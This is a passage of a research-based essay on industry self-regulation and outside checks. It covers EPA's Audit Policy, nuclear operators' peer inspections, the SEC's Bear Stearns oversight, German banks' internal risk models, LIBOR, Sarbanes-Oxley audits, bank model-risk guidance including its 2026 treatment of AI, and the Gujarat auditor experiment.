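In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, which offers lower fines to companies that report their own violations. An EPA fine recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule and adds a punitive amount based on how serious the violation was. EPA waives the punitive amount if the company found the violation through a regular audit programme, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. A company without such a programme can still get a 75% reduction in that amount. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

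A company that confesses avoids further punishment but still has to give up what it saved, so confessing makes much more financial sense for some violations than for others. Suppose a plant saved $90,000 by delaying a new filter and would face a further $60,000 in punishment if caught. Confessing costs it $90,000 for certain, while keeping quiet costs it $150,000 if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside the cost of the filter, confessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 60% (90 ÷ 150).

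Now suppose the plant failed to file a form. This saved it $1,000, and the punishment would be $9,000. Confessing is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 10%. The policy should therefore attract mostly confessions of paperwork violations.

Pfaff and colleagues compared cases under the policy with EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the violations that companies reported themselves, but only 17.0% of those in ordinary cases. The fines that EPA proposed before any discount also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

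EPA presented the number of disclosures as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But of the 600 violations described in one EPA newsletter, 511 were apparently failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and local fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. These reports had some value, because firefighters need to know where the acid is, but they are little evidence of whether companies were finding and disclosing illegal emissions.

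A company's report of its own minor violation could still matter if the company had also started checking the rest of its operations more carefully. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, found some support for this in enforcement of the Clean Air Act. Facilities that reported their own violations later had better compliance records, and regulators inspected them less often, especially if their past records were good.

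The lighter treatment makes the better records harder to interpret. Toffel and Short note that regulators' goodwill might also lead to more lenient inspections, which could improve a facility's record without any change in its conduct. Earlier research, some of it their own, found that companies were more likely to disclose violations after an inspection or enforcement action, so voluntary disclosure seems to depend quite heavily on the fear of being caught.

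### Inspections and threats

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies follow through on a commitment to police themselves. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to see whether the commitment led to better compliance.

Companies were more likely to follow through on policing themselves when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors.

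This creates a problem for regulators who hope to save money. EPA had said that self-policing might make formal investigation and enforcement unnecessary, and fewer inspections are an attractive reward for companies that take part. But if EPA inspected a whole industry less often, it could remove the pressure that made self-policing work. Reducing inspections only for a few companies with good records is probably safer, as long as inspectors keep visiting their competitors.

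Companies that committed to self-policing under an explicit threat of inspections, however, were less likely to follow through than those that committed without one. EPA sometimes warned an industry that more inspections were coming and invited companies to report themselves first, an offer it described in a letter to small steel mills as a "unique opportunity".

This is puzzling, because inspections and threats should both make companies afraid of getting caught. Short and Toffel attribute the difference to motivation. A company that chooses to police itself may come to see compliance as its own responsibility, while a company that acts under threat may do only enough to satisfy the agency. Timing could also matter. A letter sets a deadline for a response, after which the pressure may fade, but regular inspections keep the chance of discovery high.

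Another possible explanation is that EPA sent its warnings to industries where it already expected trouble, and that companies there would have followed through less often even without a warning. The result gives reason to doubt that threats produce lasting change, but it is weak evidence that they make things worse.

Companies with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Self-policing was therefore least effective at the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace traditional enforcement.

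### Better results from ISO 14001

Responsible Care's weak record on pollution was not unusual. Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found that voluntary environmental programmes generally disappointed. Darnall blamed weak goals and companies that took credit without meeting them, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008).

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has done better than Responsible Care. Both set out how a company should organise its environmental work without limiting pollution, but companies normally need an outside auditor to certify that they meet ISO 14001.

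Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They describe the standard as a club whose members share a good reputation that none could get by taking the same steps alone. In a 2006 study, Toffel found that the standard attracted plants that were already cleaner, and that these plants then improved more than similar ones that did not join, which suggests that joining itself had an effect.

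Outside certification is an obvious explanation, though the two schemes differ in other ways. Some companies also had a strong commercial reason to take part. In 1999 Ford decided to require its main suppliers to adopt the standard's practices, starting in 2003 (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). Refusing would be expensive for a parts maker that depends on Ford, even though no law requires it to join.

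Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with laws that government inspectors already enforced. Their result is good evidence that a voluntary standard can help companies obey the law, but much weaker evidence that the standard would work without the law.

### The argument over 33/50

EPA's 33/50 programme had the clear goals that Responsible Care lacked. It asked companies to reduce their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, as Grayson (1992) explains in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*. Companies faced no penalty if they refused or fell short.

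Maxwell and colleagues linked falling releases of these same chemicals to the threat of regulation. EPA launched the programme in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so some of the reductions it counted happened before any company could join.

Researchers have disagreed about how much of the rest the programme caused. Some found that it improved participants' performance, while others found little effect. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) suggest that a programme with no specific reward or penalty may be credited with reductions that companies were going to make anyway.

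However, companies may have joined the programme in the hope of lighter enforcement, a possibility that Innes and Sam (2008) examine. EPA said that it offered no such benefit, but Innes and Sam argue that an unofficial promise could be good policy if it leads participants to adopt better management and pollute less. If companies did join for this reason, the programme's appeal depended on EPA having laws that it could enforce more or less strictly.

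### Laws that require a plan but not a result

Some laws make companies examine their own pollution but let them decide what to do about it. Coglianese and Nash call this management-based regulation. In Massachusetts, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires companies to track toxic chemicals through their facilities, write a plan to use less of them, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the law's criteria. Companies don't have to follow the plan, and the law sets no targets for individual companies.

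Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found more than the symbolic compliance that this approach seems to invite. Bennear compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country, in the 14 states that had adopted such laws and in states that had not. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their operations to produce less pollution in the first place.

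The companies in this study could not choose whether the law applied to them, short of moving, so the study avoids the main selection problem in the research on voluntary schemes. But states chose whether to pass such a law, and those that did may also have had keener environmental groups or stricter inspectors. Massachusetts passed its law after residents of the town of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Environmental campaigners seemed likely to win a ban or phase-out of many toxic chemicals, and industry negotiated the planning law to avoid one. Companies there may have made cuts partly because they feared that the campaigners would try again.

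Planning might help because managers know their own factories better than regulators do, and a compulsory search may turn up savings that nobody had looked for. Responsible Care asked for a similar search, but companies could stay out, and those that joined assessed their own progress. Companies covered by the state laws could not opt out, and in Massachusetts someone with state authorisation had to certify the plan. The comparison is far from perfect, but it suggests that a law can change behaviour by requiring companies to look for savings, even when it does not tell them what to do next.

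Planning will achieve less when a company finds that a reduction would be expensive. It can then write an honest plan, get it certified and do nothing. Penalties can help, but only if regulators can tell what the company is doing.

### How nuclear operators police one another

The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' shared risk that a serious accident at any reactor could turn the public against all of them.

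The institute sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, including some from other companies, to inspect each plant. They watch people work, speak to managers and grade the plant's performance. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people who understand what the grade means. Responsible Care's leaders also met and could embarrass one another, but they had to rely on what each company reported about itself.

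Insurance gives the nuclear institute more influence. The industry's mutual insurer requires companies to belong to the institute, so a company that resents the institute's inspectors can't leave without risking its insurance.

King and Lenox report Rees's judgement that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement is harder to test than the claims about Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost every company in a small industry tends to join such a scheme at about the same time, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. The government regulator also changed its approach after Three Mile Island, so the institute's effect is difficult to separate from the regulator's.

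The institute had other advantages. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish companies that ignored the institute. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice chose to show the commission its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the commission inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

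Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on this power. Its inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The company had to satisfy the commission before it could restart the reactors, and every month of delay cost it money. The institute used the shutdown to press the board for new leadership, and the senior executives left. The board could have acted on the same criticisms years earlier, but ignoring them cost the company very little while the plant was running.

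## Internal risk models and controls in banking and accounting

Bank supervisors have less to observe than nuclear inspectors, who can watch people work, because the main danger in banking is that borrowers will fail to repay. The bank usually estimates how likely that is, since it knows its borrowers and keeps the records. The supervisor then relies on the bank's estimate when judging whether the bank has enough capital, which is the funding that comes from its owners rather than from lenders. Capital absorbs losses first, so a bank with $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its lenders lose anything.

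This works well if the bank wants an accurate answer. But a bank's owners often prefer to hold less capital than would be safe for everyone else, partly because deposit insurance and government rescues pass some of the losses on to others. If a lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, the bank gains by underestimating its risk.

### The investment bank programme

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority over stockbrokers but not over the investment banks that owned the largest of them. No law required these parent companies to measure their capital or hold liquid assets (cash and things they could sell quickly), according to remarks by SEC chairman Christopher Cox on the SEC's website. In 2004 the SEC tried to fill the gap with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which banks could join or leave as they chose. The five largest investment banks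 joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

They had good reasons to volunteer. Volunteering let their stockbroking subsidiaries use mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard rule to calculate how much capital they needed. The European Union was also about to restrict financial groups without a group-wide supervisor.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) sets out what the banks agreed to in return. Each parent company had to document its risk controls, report regularly on its finances and open its books to inspectors. It also had to hold enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, and keep its capital above 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting counts an asset at less than its full value if it looks safe. There was disagreement within the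 SEC about the 10%, which staff later insisted was only a figure to report and not a requirement.

The programme set no limit on total borrowing. Bear Stearns's assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of roughly 3% in their value would have wiped out that capital. The bank still met the 10% standard because risk weighting reduced the asset total used in the calculation.

Lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns in the week of 10 March 2008. They refused to lend even against collateral worth more than the loan, and by the weekend the bank faced bankruptcy or a sale. JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. Earlier that month Bear Stearns had held $21 billion in liquid assets, more than four times the $5 billion the programme required.

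The programme's liquidity test assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral and needed to plan for a year-long crisis. By 2006, Bear Stearns had doubts about the test. For its own planning, it used a 60-day test that did not assume secured loans would be available, and it began arranging such loans in advance. Its assessment was more realistic than its supervisor's, but still not good enough to save it.

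Official and internal figures for trading risk also differed. Banks often summarise this risk as "value at risk", an estimate of the most they should lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. The Inspector General found that Bear Stearns used value at risk more for reporting to the SEC than for managing the firm, and that its traders relied on other models.

SEC staff knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. They had seen its mortgage holdings exceed its internal limits, and they knew that its risk management team was understaffed and had too little expertise in mortgages. The bank still had not finished reviewing its mortgage models when it collapsed. Yet SEC staff did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

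The SEC was also lax about procedure. It admitted four of the five banks before completing their inspections. Its staff let internal auditors carry out a review that the rules assigned to external auditors, whose work a separate board regulates. Staff also never asked any bank's directors how much risk they were willing to take.

The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the Inspector General's outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff and had relied on their informal notes. It compared itself to a builder who put up a ten-foot levee when the standards called for eight feet, then faced a fifteen-foot storm surge. The comparison is fair as far as the standards go, since they came from international rules for ordinary banks, and the audit did not claim to show that weak supervision caused the collapse. The comparison is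 a weaker answer to the charge that staff saw specific problems at one bank and did not press it to fix them.

The SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), issued on 26 September, confirmed that the programme was ending. Cox said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", because banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's mandate. By then the programme had little left to supervise, because Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

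Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. Bear Stearns stayed in the programme and met its numerical standards, so it would also have complied with a law that imposed the same standards. Blaming the lack of a law also shifted responsibility from the SEC to Congress. Banks that left the programme would have lost their favourable capital treatment and risked trouble in Europe, so the SEC probably had more bargaining power than Cox suggested.

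But the lack of a law does help explain why the staff were so timid. The Inspector General's expert found no sign that they had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, and thought they behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the ratio stayed above 10%. Cox later asked Congress for powers that included restricting a weakening bank's business and making it sell parts of itself, which would have allowed the staff to act on what they already knew.

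### How a lower estimate cuts a bank's capital

German bank supervisors had binding rules, and a bank needed their approval before using a model to set its capital. The rules came from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Under its first standard, from 1988, a bank generally needed the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for one to a risky company. Risky companies pay more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to them. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks link the capital for each loan to their own estimate of its risk.

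The most important estimate is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. A formula turns this chance into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million without collateral and reports a 0.38% chance of default, when the true chance is 0.54%.

| | As reported | With the true chance |
|---|---|---|
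| Chance of default within a year | 0.38% | 0.54% |
| Risk weight | 65% | 76% |
| Capital required | €520,000 | €608,000 |

Reporting the lower chance of default lets the bank fund the loan with €88,000 less of its owners' money, even though the loan and the borrower are as risky as before.

These figures come from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), which studied corporate loans in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 mostly large ones chose to use models. A bank could not switch all its loans at once. It had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors then examined the model before the loans it covered could move to the new system. So for several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others that had not yet moved.

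This delay gave Behn and colleagues an unusually good comparison. A machinery maker, for example, might borrow from two of the 45 banks, one that has already moved its loan to the new system and one that is still waiting for approval. Both banks must report the chance that the company will default within a year, and their estimates should be similar because the borrower is the same. But only the first bank can reduce the capital it must hold by reporting a low estimate.

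For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not. The result held after the study also allowed for differences between banks in each year. Loans with the lower estimates had similar or higher losses, and banks charged these borrowers more interest, which suggests that somebody at the bank knew about the risk.

The shortfall was largest where it saved banks the most capital. When the estimated chance of default is below about 1%, even a small reduction in the estimate sharply cuts the required capital. The table divides the loans under the new system into four equal groups and compares the capital implied by banks' reports with the capital implied by actual defaults.

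| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with reports | Capital per €100 lent, from reports | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of that increase came from the loans that looked safest. The period included a recession, which could make any honest forecast look too optimistic. However, the same banks' estimates for loans that had not yet moved were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

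Banks underestimated risk mainly on new loans. They do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which supervisors might have noticed. Among loans under the new system, banks underestimated defaults in 2010 by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that bank staff may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates of default risk for the same company.

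Honest mistakes, rather than cheating, may explain some of the shortfall. If several banks misjudge a company's risk, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the records would contain too many optimistic estimates. But a bank that sincerely thought a borrower was unusually safe would have had little reason to charge it more.

The German supervisors had the legal power that the SEC lacked but still missed the problem. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, with too few loans in each to prove a pattern, and they could not see the interest rates that would have helped reveal it. Meanwhile, the banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Basel III, the next version of the standard, kept internal models but limited banks' discretion in building them and how far banks can use them to reduce capital.

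### LIBOR's move from a trade association to statute

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) also depended on what banks reported about themselves. It was an average of the interest rates at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another. Lenders and traders around the world used it to set payments. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade association, ran it.

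A bank could profit from a small change in the average. Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion. Raising the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point earns the trader $250,000 ($10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼). The trader only has to persuade a colleague to report a slightly higher figure, and an outsider would struggle to prove that figure wrong because it is an opinion about what a loan would have cost. *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013) quotes press criticism that described the secretive committee overseeing the rate as a symptom of self-regulation that had failed to stop traders from manipulating the rate for profit.

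The UK government asked Martin Wheatley, the incoming head of its financial conduct regulator, to propose reforms to LIBOR. The Wheatley Review (2012) recommended statutory regulation, stronger sanctions and new institutions to run the rate. Its press notice, *Independent review into LIBOR published*, called the system "broken" and said that the association should lose responsibility for it. Mondaq's *The Future of LIBOR* adds that the review also called for regulators to approve the individuals involved and to have civil and criminal powers. The government accepted the recommendations in full and promised legislation, which Parliament passed that December.

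The review also recommended that banks support their figures with evidence of relevant transactions. In the compliance test, criminal penalties increase the legal consequences of getting caught (S), and evidence of transactions increases the chance of getting caught (p). German banks underestimated their risks even though they were already under binding rules, so there was good reason to doubt that penalties alone would have fixed LIBOR.

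### What an outside check adds to a legal duty

US company accounts offer a way to study the outside check separately from the law. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. A control might require a second person to approve each large payment. Managers must disclose any serious gap in the controls, known as a material weakness.

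Section 404(b) of the Act also requires the company's independent auditor to attest to this assessment by examining the controls and reporting on whether they work. *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that a 2010 law permanently exempted small companies (those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares). Regulators had already postponed the requirement for most of them. The law still requires their managers to assess the controls and report honestly, but an outside auditor does not have to check the assessment.

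*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated what the exemption saved and what it cost. According to Free Writings (2018), the paper calculated the savings by comparing how much audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014. It estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014.

But some of these companies had weaknesses that they failed to disclose. Researchers have to infer these weaknesses because no report records them. Ge and colleagues estimated that failing to fix the problems lowered the companies' operating performance by a total of $719 million. Investors also learned of the problems late, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

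Adding the two costs together would be misleading, because the delay mostly moved money from people who bought the shares too early to people who sold them in time, whereas poor performance is a loss to the business itself. Counting only the $719 million from poor performance, the exemption cost nearly twice as much as it saved. That figure may be too high, since companies with weak controls may also have had weak managers, whom an auditor's report would not have replaced.

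Every exempt company saved the audit fee, but only those with hidden weaknesses suffered from leaving them unfixed. A well-run small company could reasonably regard the audit as a waste of money, especially since GAO later found that the Act costs smaller companies more in proportion to their size.

In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption from the internal control audit to more companies with low revenues. In *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020), it weighed the savings in audit fees against possible effects on fraud and on the detection of weaknesses. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies under the revenue threshold with those just over it, before and after the change. They found no evidence that the newly exempt companies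 had more material weaknesses or more errors in their accounts. Few of these companies kept paying for the audit voluntarily.

This is good evidence against a large, quick decline in the quality of accounts. It is weaker evidence about hidden weaknesses, because a company that stops looking for problems may also stop reporting them. Some of the newly exempt companies had also had these audits in earlier years and may have kept the controls their auditors made them build. If so, the outside check could matter most for companies that have never had one.

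### Guidance with a bank examiner behind it

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered how banks should govern and validate their models, including by comparing predictions with outcomes. It also introduced many banks to "effective challenge", the independent criticism that the benefits agency's board was meant to provide. Like other supervisory guidance, it did not have the force of law.

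Banks followed SR 11-7 anyway. The trade site RiskTemplate, in *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for model risk, even among financial technology companies, insurers and asset managers, because it was the most concrete document available.

A US bank needs a charter to operate, and its examiners can read its internal files and order it to stop unsafe practices. A bank that ignored the guidance would have had to explain to examiners how else it was controlling its models. In the compliance test, S was therefore well above zero, even though the guidance itself carried no penalty. Nuclear operators were in a similar position because a voluntary institute advised them and a regulator could shut them down.

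This explanation fits the insurers and asset managers less well, because bank examiners did not supervise them. They may have copied the guidance because it was cheaper than writing their own, which would also be consistent with the test, since C would be low.

The wide adoption of SR 11-7 shows that the guidance was influential, but not that it made models safer. Supervisors tightened many other bank rules after the 2008 crisis, so it would be difficult to credit any later improvement to one document. Judged by measured changes in conduct, the case for SR 11-7 is weaker than its reputation suggests.

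The design of the US guidance still compares well with the programmes that failed. SEC staff had seen the trouble at Bear Stearns but doubted their power to intervene. German supervisors could reject a model but lacked the evidence to show that it was wrong. LIBOR's trade association was poorly placed both to intervene and to get evidence. A US bank examiner can intervene, and if the bank follows the guidance, the examiner can also read a record of how its models' predictions turned out. But the bank writes that record, so an examiner who never tests it against outside evidence could, like the German supervisors, be unable to show that a model is wrong.

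#### The 2026 replacement and AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, a shorter set of principles aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's earlier guidance the same day.

The new text lets a bank classify a model as immaterial, based on how much business depends on it and what it is for, and then do little more than keep it on a list and watch for changes. A bank with an urgent need may also use a model before validating it, as long as it takes extra care. These provisions are sensible ways to avoid wasting effort on trivial models, but a bank in a hurry can also use either one to justify skipping a check, much as the benefits agency does when it redefines "high-risk".

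Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. If banks keep up expensive validation anyway, that will be better evidence of a lasting change in conduct than anything they did when they expected examiners to ask about it.

SR 26-2 covers AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, unless they are generative (producing text or other content) or agentic (carrying out tasks with some independence). The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls under its own risk management. In July 2026, the consultancy CRA (2026) reported that the agencies were planning a request for information on both.

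A bank could therefore have detailed guidance for the model that scores a loan application and none for an AI agent that gathers the documents, questions the applicant and recommends a decision. An examiner could still step in if the agent led the bank to break the law or take unsafe risks. But there is no shared standard for what the bank should have tested before using the agent, so the examiner would have less basis for judging it until something went wrong.

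## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited

Bank examiners need evidence produced by someone other than the bank. It usually comes from an outside auditor, but in most markets the organisation being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $20,000 in future profit from a factory that will switch to a competitor after a bad report, and would lose a licence worth $200,000 if caught writing a false one. Lying is then profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10% (20 ÷ 200). Factories can also avoid auditors who would never lie and hire ones with a reputation for leniency, so the market can fill up with lenient auditors even if no one asks for a false report.

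In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. So they created a market in the Indian state of Gujarat in which it did not (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme's written rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

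Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Most factories in the study made textiles, and auditing a textile factory properly, including laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost money, so many were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry had gone to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

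The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put a random half under a new system and assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

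In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of these factories too, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports under each system with the factories' actual pollution.

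#### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where factories chose their auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

Auditors also tended to report particulate readings a little below the legal limit. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which a factory appears compliant but not suspiciously clean.

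| Factories | Auditors' readings in this range | Re-checks in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an auditor assigned and paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

If the factories had cleaned up just enough to stay legal, the re-checks would have fallen in this range too. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to invent a barely legal figure than to take a sample, even when the sample would have made the client look better.

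Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where they did not depend on the factory for their fee. The improvement therefore more plausibly came from better incentives than from better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still invent figures. Random assignment would probably also have achieved little if auditors had lacked the money to take samples.

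#### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. Factories under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

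Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, many of which were far above the limits. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, the re-checks averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories whose water received no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, a large improvement that would still leave the average factory at more than four times the limit.

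A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group raised the estimated average effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same factories had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The dirtiest factories responded because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it saved these penalties mostly for the worst cases. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about 10% of the factories in the study. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of its actions when its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

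In the compliance test, honest audits raised the chance of discovery (p), which mattered to the worst polluters because they already faced a high legal penalty (S). Factories slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report and largely carried on as before. The experiment is strong evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid where a regulator already punishes the violations they find, but it does not show that honest audits would reduce pollution without such a regulator.

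Around 30% of the factories filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest may have been among them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might find ways to collude with the people who re-check their work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the new system's cost at $1,300 per factory, including cleanup, and its benefit at $7,300.

### Certified management systems, unchanged emissions

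Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, after years of letting members assess themselves. Accredited auditors had to visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Every member had to complete certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft, compared 409 member plants with 526 other plants between 1996 and 2010. After certification began, average toxic air releases fell by 58,000 pounds more at member plants than at the others. But member plants polluted more to start with, and the typical fall was about 46% at member plants and 50% elsewhere.

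After accounting for differences between plants and for general trends, the draft found no robust effect. Some versions show members improving faster in 2009 and 2010, perhaps because certification took a few years to work or because the recession affected the two groups differently. The published paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), used 821 plants and again found no discernible average effect. A modest benefit remains possible, since one of the draft's estimates is compatible with anything from a 12% reduction to a 26% increase.

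Much of this is probably explained by the certifiers' instructions, which were to check whether a company had a management system for setting environmental goals, assigning responsibility and reviewing progress. The code still set no limit on emissions, so a certifier could honestly pass a plant that was releasing as much as ever, as long as the company had such a system. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had to report a measurement that someone else could repeat.

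ISO 14001 complicates this explanation, because its auditors also examine management systems, yet researchers found that certified plants improved. Vidovic and colleagues point out that Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001's. If outside certification were the main reason for ISO 14001's success, Responsible Care should have improved after 2005 too. Pressure from customers such as Ford may have mattered more, or the companies that chose ISO 14001 may have been readier to improve.

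By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988. Chemical companies outside Responsible Care had to follow those rules too, so certification added less.

### Privacy seals

In the early years of online shopping, websites also needed to reassure strangers. A company called TRUSTe charged them up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal, and it earned nothing from applicants it turned away.

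Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the seal indicated that a site was trustworthy. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used an isolated computer to install any programs the site offered and scan for spyware.

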